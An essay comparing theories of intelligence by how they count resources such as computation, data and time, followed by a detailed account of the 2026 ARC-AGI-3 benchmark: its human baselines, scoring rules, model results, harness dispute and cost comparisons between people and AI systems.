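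Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the preference for simplicity. The choice of programming language for measuring an environment's complexity can also change the ranking of two agents, a problem Legg and Hutter admit they haven't solved.

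Under Legg and Hutter's definition, Deep Blue has almost no intelligence, because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complicated environment. They rank it below a very basic program that remembers which action has produced the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. The basic program would lose every game of chess, but it can earn a little reward in almost any environment.

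The formula does not include computation. The environment waits for the agent's next move, so an agent that thinks for a second and one that thinks for a million years get the same score if they act alike. The score does depend on how quickly an agent learns. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it does something different from its previous action, and the reward halves every turn. An agent that learns this by the second turn collects 1/2 in total, compared with 1/16 for one that learns it by the fifth.

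Legg and Hutter defend leaving computation out of the definition. They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent already works under them and the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

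The rat example is persuasive about computation but much less so about learning. If a rat learned to speak after listening for one day, most people would think it more intelligent than a human who took years to speak equally well. Legg and Hutter can agree, since their formula rewards fast learners. The argument that limits are universal is weaker, because it doesn't help compare two agents whose limits differ by a factor of a million.

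The formula sets no limit on computation, so the top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with its experience and every future that might follow. No computer can run AIXI. No program can compute K in general, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter don't claim that people would score well. Because much of the human brain specialises in signals from human senses, they suggest that some learning programs might score higher than people over all environments.

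### Doing one's best with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system works under those conditions if it is finite, real-time and open. A nurse in an emergency department meets all three criteria. The nurse has limited attention. Patients keep arriving while others are waiting, and a late answer is less useful than an early one and may be useless. Any patient may have a complaint the nurse has never seen.

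The program that checks all 7,680 expressions in the number puzzle has no intelligence in this sense, because it has a complete method and enough time to carry it out. Wang says the same of ordinary programs for sorting and arithmetic, however useful they are. He argues that a system that solves a problem can still have been short of knowledge and time, because the shortage exists when the system starts work, before it knows what the solution will take.

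On Wang's view, a machine could become less intelligent at a task as its hardware improves, because with enough computing power it could stop adapting and just calculate. Legg and Hutter would call this absurd. Wang can accept it, on the grounds that a task no longer demands intelligence once the machine has a known method and enough resources to run it. His view also leaves little room for "superintelligence". Machines may solve far more problems than people do, but if they adapt by the same principles, they have more power and not a higher kind of intelligence.

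Wang's definition is better for deciding whether something is intelligent than for ranking intelligent things. For example, two nurses may both adapt under the same pressure while one loses more patients. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

### Dividing by what a system uses

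In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure that ranks systems by both results and resources. It first calculates how small a target the system hit, by dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved by the number of all possible outcomes. If 15 of the 7,680 expressions for some hand of the number puzzle make 24, finding one means hitting a target of 1 in 512, which is worth 9 bits because 512 is 2⁹. The measure then divides the bits by the resources used.

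A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* compared two tasks: writing 10 million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same, and writing 10 million that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences satisfy the first task, so Yudkowsky's measure gives it 9,999,999 bits. Many more satisfy the second, so it gets fewer bits, although a few lines of code can do the first and composing a song is hard. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be harder for somebody guessing blindly. That is true, but it means that the number of bits measures how rare a success is and is a poor guide to how much thought it took.

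Yudkowsky conceded in the same essay that dividing by resources was "very naive". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations. But blind guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) tries to hit a 40-bit target, so at one guess per operation the first mind did about as well as blind guessing. An 80-bit target takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses, and the second mind hit it with about 600 billion times fewer operations.

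Ratios mislead with ordinary test scores too. Suppose system A solves 90 of 100 tasks using 1,000 units of computation, and system B solves 60 using 10 units. A third device prints the same answer to every task, is right once by chance, and uses a thousandth of a unit. The table scores all three in several ways. The last two rows multiply the number of tasks solved by the value of each, measured in units of computation, and subtract the units used.

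| Way of scoring | System A | System B | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 90 | 60 | 1 |
| Tasks solved per unit | 0.09 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Net value, each task worth 20 units | 800 | 1,190 | 20 |
| Net value, each task worth 100 units | 8,000 | 5,990 | 100 |

A does better on results alone. B's ratio of results to resources is 67 times A's, but the useless device's ratio is 167 times B's. Anything that uses almost no resources scores well on a ratio, however little it does. Subtracting the resources used from the value of the results avoids this problem, and resource rationality does the same with the resources used in thinking. The ranking of A and B then depends on how much a solved task is worth. A solves 30 more tasks for 990 more units, so it is the better choice if each task is worth more than 33 units.

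The net value shows which system to use, but not which is more intelligent. Judging that would require knowing how each does with other budgets. A might solve 65 tasks when limited to 10 units, and so beat B at B's budget. Or B might solve 95 with 1,000 units, and so beat A at A's. B could also use the extra 990 units to retry each task, which would help if its failures are due to chance and a checker can spot the successes, but not if it always fails the same 40 tasks. Two scores at two different budgets can't distinguish these cases.

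Yudkowsky's essay was partly a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who preferred to ask how a system's output changes with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. Humans rank above evolution because Yudkowsky expects that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would design far better things than evolution has. Systems tested only on different budgets have no ranking until someone tests them on equal ones.

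### What a learner starts with

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also measures efficiency, but the resource that matters is information. Chollet, who devised the ARC grid puzzles, argues that skill alone shows little, since a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Two systems that start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks differ in intelligence if one ends up more skilled. Leaving out the weights for how likely each course of training is, a task contributes

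value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's score, and the score is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. A system that starts with 200 bits of relevant information has priors of 0.2, and if it takes in another 300 relevant bits in training, its experience is 0.3. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution not supplied by the system's starting state or by the simplest answer to its training examples. If that is 0.4, the system scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 for the task, before multiplying by skill and value. A slower learner with the same priors that needs 600 relevant bits in training scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5.

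Under Chollet's measure, useless or repeated data don't lower a system's score once it has learned what they contain. But if one learner needs only ten examples, and another needs those ten and 90 more, the measure counts all 100 against the slower one. A system that started with the complete answer would have a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it would score zero however well it performed.

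Chollet deliberately leaves computation, time, energy and the risks a learner takes out of his formula, though he says others could add them. The 1,000 units and the 10 therefore don't matter in his comparison of systems A and B. He would ask how many similar tasks each had practised on and what its developers had built in. Even then, the scores of 90 and 60 would not allow a comparison, because he holds that learning efficiency can be compared only at the same level of skill. The comparison would need to measure how much practice each system needed to reach, say, 60. This also excludes the device that prints one answer, since it never reaches that score.

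Chollet thinks Legg and Hutter are mistaken in trying to avoid any human bias, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a page by eye, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest. They are bad at three-dimensional packing puzzles and can hardly do four-dimensional ones. Chollet therefore proposes to test machines on the range of tasks that people can learn, and to assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things act to reach goals.

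Chollet's definition is more useful than Legg and Hutter's for comparing machines with people, but no easier to calculate. The shortest program that solves a task is equally hard to find in both formulas, so a real test can only try to keep prior knowledge roughly equal and count the practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

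The definition of intelligence affects how we judge today's systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Someone who judges intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve may well agree, but a follower of Chollet would first have to ask how many of those problems resemble the training data.

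### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would seem intelligent but, he argued, would not be. Suppose a judge types messages for an hour and has to decide whether a person or a machine is replying. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers with unlimited time could write down a sensible reply to everything the judge might type, at every point in every conversation. The machine would then look up the conversation so far in a table of these replies and print the next line. Block thought the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend on what produces it.

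Legg and Hutter reply that a machine is intelligent if it does well in a huge variety of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. Their position is consistent, but many people share Block's reaction that such a table isn't intelligent, perhaps because it would have to be so large.

At about 1 bit per character, 60 five-letter words from the judge carry about 300 bits. The judge could therefore open the conversation in roughly 2³⁰⁰ ways, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the lookup table needs an answer for each. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even for these openings alone, the table would not fit with one entry on each atom.

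Block anticipated this, and answered that the argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. That may be enough for an argument about the meaning of "intelligent", but it doesn't tell a judge what to conclude from a real conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that passing a long enough test is strong evidence against a lookup table, because any machine that fits inside the universe would have to work out most of its sensible replies to unpredictable questions. In a 2011 essay on computational complexity and philosophy, Scott Aaronson similarly pointed out that a table could pass the test in principle, so the interesting question is whether a program of reasonable size could. Resource limits therefore affect what a result proves, even for someone who doesn't think they belong in the definition.

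The argument rules out only a lookup table. A language model stores far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ conversations, so it can't be Block's machine, but it might still rely on many memorised phrases and a few shallow rules. The argument also depends on how many questions the judge might ask. The answers to a benchmark's 1,000 published questions fit in a small file, so a high score on it proves much less than a high score on questions nobody has seen before.

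In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thinker that can't work out what matters in a changing world in time to act on it is not intelligent in any practical sense, however sophisticated its thinking is. A person could in principle run a language model with pencil and paper. For a model with 70 billion adjustable settings, producing one token takes about 140 billion multiplications and additions. At one a second, that would take about 4,400 years.

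The replies would be identical to the computer's, and Legg and Hutter's formula would give them the same score. Dennett's argument is convincing when circumstances change while the thinker is still working, as they do for a driver or Wang's real-time systems, but less so for a problem that can wait. A mathematician who takes ten years over a proof doesn't seem less intelligent than one who takes nine, and a chess program on a slower computer understands each position just as well but examines fewer of them before its time runs out.

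### A child's words and a model's text

When people compare language models with humans, the resource that comes up most often is the amount of experience each needs to learn. Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, so a five-year-old has heard between 10 million and 35 million, and a twelve-year-old at most about 84 million. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, its 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is about 130,000 times the twelve-year-old's maximum. Griffiths made the comparison in years for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose training text would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud at 150 words a minute, counting each token as a word.

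In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models learn from 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He suggested several reasons why children might need so much less. They may start with concepts that language models lack, they see and touch the things people talk about, and they learn by interacting with others who adjust to them.

The second suggestion can reverse the comparison. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than any language model has read. If the senses collect a billion bits a second, a child takes in about 7 million gigabytes over 16,000 waking hours, compared with about 60,000 gigabytes for Llama's text. But most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive. Blind children also learn to talk at much the same age as sighted ones, so what children see can't be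 the main reason they need so few words.

Counting words also compares learners who end up knowing very different things. A model that has read 11 trillion words can answer questions about tax law in several languages, which no five-year-old can. By Chollet's rule, a fair comparison would count the words a model needs to reach a child's level.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest held since 2023, comes closer to testing this. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence, and the organisers test its grammar and other language skills. In the first contest, the winning models beat some that had trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner combined two standard ways of training, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. In that year's track for models trained on both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.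 The 2025 contest added a track in which models could learn by interacting with a teacher, which is closer to Frank's third suggestion.

These results show that most of those trillions of words are unnecessary for learning grammar, but not that models learn as efficiently as children. The organisers still found that models did worse than people on many tests, and children learn much else from the same conversations, such as how to tell when somebody is joking.

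If evolution trained people before birth, as Griffiths suggests, a child's learning should be compared with what an already trained model can learn from a little new data, and there is evidence that this can be a lot. In 2024 Google reported that its model Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, learned to translate English into it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit to such models comes from the example sentences and hardly any from the grammar. This suggests that the model learned less like a student working through a textbook, but it still learned from a very small sample.

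Evolution could pass on very little, which weakens the comparison with it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte. Most of it has nothing to do with language, and nobody inherits vocabulary. Chollet notes that evolution can encode only what affected survival and stayed the same for long periods, and that people share much of their innate knowledge with other primates. But evolution may have used the experience of an enormous number of ancestors to select the genome's contents. Whether a newborn starts with little or a great deal depends on whether one counts the information it inherits or the experience that went into selecting it. Chollet's formula counts the information, for both people and machines.

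Another reply is that developers train a model once and millions of people use it. If 100 million people share a model that read 11 trillion words, its training comes to 110,000 words per person, about one long novel. A hundred million twelve-year-olds have together heard hundreds of times as many words as the model read. This is a good answer to the objection that training is wasteful, but it doesn't show that the model is good at learning, because copying what a learner knows doesn't make it learn faster.

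### Paying for data with computation

Data and computation are partly interchangeable, so a system can look efficient in its use of one and wasteful in its use of the other. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, entries that used more computation in training tended to score higher, although all had the same limit on training words.

CompressARC, a system for solving ARC puzzles, learns only from the puzzle it is working on. It starts with 76,000 random parameters and trains on that puzzle's few examples for about 20 minutes on a graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and won an award from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions. A person may need only seconds to see the rule in such a puzzle, but has a lifetime's experience of shapes and objects to draw on.

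*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who writes as mvakde, describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The 67 cents covers both the training and the answers, and mvakde complains that ARC Prize's charts leave out the cost of training language models. But the small model had its own advantage because it trained on all the puzzles together. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so much of what looked like learning from a few examples was learning from other puzzles.

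The number of examples a learner needs also depends on what it is learning. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe mice that needed about 10,000 trials, over three to six weeks, to reach about 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice laboratory task. Mice that were free to explore a burrow-like maze with 63 junctions learned the way to a reward after finding it about ten times. By this count, the same species learns a thousand times faster in the maze than on the laboratory task. A single figure for how efficiently humans or machines learn would hide differences at least as large, so test designers have to choose tasks on which neither side has a head start, or else state which side has one.

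### When efficiency matters in itself

Efficient learning matters in itself when no more data can be collected, as in cosmology. A method that needs a million patients will never work for a disease that only 30 people have. Efficient learning also matters for predicting how a system will handle something new. If a system gained its skill at one task from a million examples, that skill is weak evidence of how well it will do a different task after seeing three. How quickly it learned earlier unfamiliar tasks is much better evidence, which is the main reason to prefer Chollet's definition when "intelligence" is meant to predict performance outside a test.

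For other purposes, only the result matters. A proof is just as valid if the machine that found it made ten thousand failed attempts, and a patient has no reason to refuse a good drug because the search for it was wasteful. The waste matters only to people who could have used the same money or machines for something else. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay generalizes this by defining a resource as something that, once used for one goal, is no longer available for another. By that definition, using computation that would otherwise sit idle takes nothing away from other goals, so counting it against a system would be pointless.

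ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* goes further and says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This is a reasonable rule for a competition because it stops entrants from winning simply by spending more. But as a definition, it has the difficulty that Legg and Hutter raised with the rat. If the measure is dollars, an unchanged program would become more intelligent whenever the price of chips fell.

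Both standards often apply to the same system. A passenger in a driverless car has no reason to care that the car took billions of simulated miles to learn to drive, provided that it drives safely. But if a police officer at a flooded junction starts directing traffic with gestures that weren't in its training, the car has a few seconds and perhaps one example to learn what they mean.

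## ARC-AGI-3: one test scored by actions, money and energy

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account how much practice a learner needs, but nobody can calculate his formula exactly. In March 2026, ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released a practical substitute called ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. A player's score depends on how many moves they need to finish each game the first time they play it. ARC Prize also published what it paid its human testers and what some of the AI systems cost to run, which allows a comparison of humans and AI by moves, money and energy.

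### Games without instructions

The first two ARC-AGI tests used static grid puzzles that gave the solver all the evidence at the start. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather the evidence while playing.

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player doesn't know what the keys do or what counts as winning. A player might press a key, see a block slide left, notice a bar at the edge of the screen getting shorter, and guess that the bar shows how many moves remain. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

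The designers tried to leave out everything players could know from school or other games. There are no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and green doesn't mean "go". The games assume only the inborn knowledge that Chollet's definition allows. To make sure that luck wasn't enough to win, they ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. They aimed for levels that a random player would win less than once in 10,000 tries, but were more lenient with the tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

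ARC Prize has published only 25 of the games. Because of its experience with the earlier puzzles, it keeps 110 others hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its prize competition. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that developers might also have generated and trained on millions of similar puzzles. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games is less useful. However, a developer could still have trained a model on many games of the same general kind.

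### Ninety minutes in San Francisco

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. ARC Prize invited them to a testing centre in San Francisco without selecting for skill at puzzles. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. They received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of a few people who skipped quickly from game to game.

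ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, playing separately, finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. It does not mean that a typical person could finish them all. Completion rates for the public games vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
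| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Some of those who failed had understood most of the game. On bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels. On ka59, five of the ten players completed one level or none, so they probably never worked out what to do.

The way ARC Prize chose the games also favours people. It tested 414 candidate games and rejected or revised any that fewer than two people could finish. It had no rule to keep games that machines could finish but people couldn't. This suits its aim of finding what people can still do that AI can't, but it means that human success was guaranteed in advance and that a low machine score shows a weakness at one kind of task that people can do.

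### Squared moves and the median player

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the machine's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)².

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples with a human baseline of 10 actions. A machine that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The formula squares the ratio of baseline actions to the machine's actions because the designers thought 50% was too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. In official tests of commercial models, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

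Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. If a machine matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth (scoring 0.25) and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The total score is the average over all the games.

Critics had a good case that the original baseline was too hard on machines, because ARC Prize based it on the second-best player on each level, not a typical one. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions. With a baseline of 25, the middle player would score only 39% and the slowest 10%, even though both finished the level. Luck made this worse in at least one level, where players had to make an early choice without the information to make it well, and a wrong guess put the lowest number of actions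 out of reach.

In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player, which in this example raises the baseline to 40 actions. It also raised a machine's maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level no longer rules out a perfect total. ARC Prize says the changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The median still covers only people who finished the level, so someone who got stuck on level 2 doesn't affect the baseline for level 6. When only two or three people finish, as on the final levels of five of the 25 public games, the new rule picks the second-best player, like the old one. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level of every game, which is far more than a typical participant managed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded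 games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. A chart that puts humans at 100% therefore overstates the ordinary person's score by about a factor of two, which is far too little to explain the gap between people and the first models.

### From half a percent to 100%

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Much simpler programs had done better in a trial competition the previous summer, though on only three hidden games. The winner, with 12.58%, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those.

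ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, with reasoning at its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize noticed that Astra kept unusually precise notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and the steps of its plan in order.

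Other models scored low on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 78.1% on the second, but 5.81% on the third. An open model from Meta scored 89%, 57.5% and 0.42% on the same tests. Skill at the static puzzles in the first two versions evidently doesn't carry over to the games in the third, where the player has to discover the rules by acting.

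Commercial models can't enter the annual competition, because ARC Prize requires entries to be open source and to run without internet access. The results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that the track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won ARC Prize's interim prize in June, with a small open model that played by writing and running code. Another entrant, Frieder (2026), describes a similar approach in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, using an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The model tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed or ruled out in files it could consult later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking.

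### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model that controls what input it gets, what it keeps in memory and what actions it can take during a test. ARC Prize wanted as little of it as possible. In April it argued that a future general AI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task, and that scores achieved with a tailored harness partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. It had some evidence for this. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but it scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness. The tr87 result also shows that text was enough for at least one game, although some people had suspected that models were failing only because they received each screen as text while people saw a picture.

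By July a harness could raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. Their harness raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, from about 13% to 95% on the public games. A combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. But when a game went badly, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and counted the better score, while the participants in San Francisco had one attempt.

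OpenAI's complaint, published on 29 July, was about ARC Prize's software deleting the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

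Chollet largely accepted the point. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he said that a general setting is fair if the company didn't develop it for ARC-AGI-3 and offers it to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies might make their scores hard to compare, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Scores are easy to mismatch. The Decoder itself compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder hidden ones.

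In September ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the company's settings for keeping reasoning and summarising history. The table gives the score on the 55 hidden games and the cost of each run, to the nearest $100, for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
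|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off, well above its best score in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there is little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gap probably comes from how the adapter keeps the game history. In the standard harness, the run with the most reasoning was also the cheapest. A likely explanation is that a confused model makes more moves, and each move adds the cost of rereading the history.

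OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin (2026) fairly criticized that comparison in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the title goes too far, because the better model and the better memory both contributed. In the standard harness, the score rose eightfold between the two models, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the settings that took Astra to nearly 100%, Sol scored only 38.3%, even though its games were easier.

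The harness can also change which model comes first. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard-harness ranking with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. On ARC Prize's main list, GPT-6.2 Astra has 100%, which it scored with a provider adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness.

The adapter is the better choice for comparing models with people. A participant who moved a block to test an idea still remembered the idea on the next turn, so deleting a model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap that no participant had. The standard harness is useful for comparing how well models from different companies keep their own notes. A third set-up, in which Astra could write and run code, gave it more than people had, since they worked without a code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

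### One game, priced three ways

At the maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. It also estimated that a brain running on 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents a game.

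| For one game | Person | GPT-6 Astra | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | median of those who finished | 51.7% fewer on average | Astra |
| Money | $12.78 plus any bonus | about $315 | Person, by about 25 times |
| Electricity | 0.067 cents for the brain | some part of the $315 | Person, by a very wide margin |

The money comparison slightly overstates people's cost advantage because they often didn't finish. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, a finished game cost about $35 including the bonus, and the hidden games are harder. Astra finished nearly every game, so people's advantage per finished game is closer to nine times. The estimate of nine games a session may also be high. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts 2,893 attempts by 486 people, about six each, although it leaves out attempts of 30 actions or fewer. At six games a session, the fee comes to about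 $19 a game.

The energy comparison is less solid. The $315 is OpenAI's price, which has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. Dividing it by 0.067 cents, the cost of the human's energy alone, gives a ratio of about 470,000. If electricity made up only 1% of the price, the ratio would be about 4,700. The human figure also depends on what is counted. Counting only the 3 watts or so that the brain may spend on computing and communication lowers it to 0.01 cents. Counting the whole body, which a participant needs to take the test and which uses about 100 watts, raises it to about 0.33 cents.

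Frieder's entry allows a cleaner comparison because it ran for nine hours on one graphics card. A card of that type draws at most about 600 watts, so the run used up to 5.4 kilowatt-hours, worth $1.08. Even if it covered only 55 games, that is about 2 cents a game, some 30 times the figure for the brain and 6 times the figure for the whole body. The entry still cost far less than paying a participant. The card would have to rent for $78 an hour to make the cost per game equal, and such cards rent for a few dollars an hour. The entry scored 75.56%, well below Astra but probably above the average tester.

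People were much cheaper than Astra in September, but by December a weaker system was much cheaper than people. Neither calculation includes preparation. Frieder's figure excludes the cost of training the model and adapting it to these games, and the participants' fee excludes their twenty or more years of growing up. The brain still used less energy, but its advantage was far smaller than ARC Prize's figures for Astra suggest.

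### Why thinking was left out

The designers considered measuring efficiency by data, time, computation and risk, among other resources, but chose to count only actions that affect the game. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. Counting actions penalises a system that blindly tries everything, and it works the same way for people and machines, whose thinking has no common unit. It also fits Chollet's definition, which includes experience but not computation. ARC Prize separately plots each model's score against its cost.

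This choice leaves computation, the machine's most plentiful resource, unmeasured. Suppose a player has worked out the rules of a level, and the solution is some sequence of eight presses on five keys. There are 390,625 such sequences. A program can try them all in its own copy of the game in under a second, then press eight keys and score as if it had known the answer. A person who can hold three or four things in mind will try a few ideas on the screen instead, and every attempt counts toward the score. When Astra could run code, it did something close to what this program does. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, added others to handle fights and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against the game.

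But a player can search a copy of the game only after discovering the rules, and discovering them takes real moves. The models failed at this part of the test in March, and unlimited thinking does not replace it. Before the release, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because it thought a machine might solve a game and still need far more exploration than a person. This remained true of systems that search by trial and error, but the strongest models tended either to fail or, once they understood how a game worked, to finish in about as many moves as a person.

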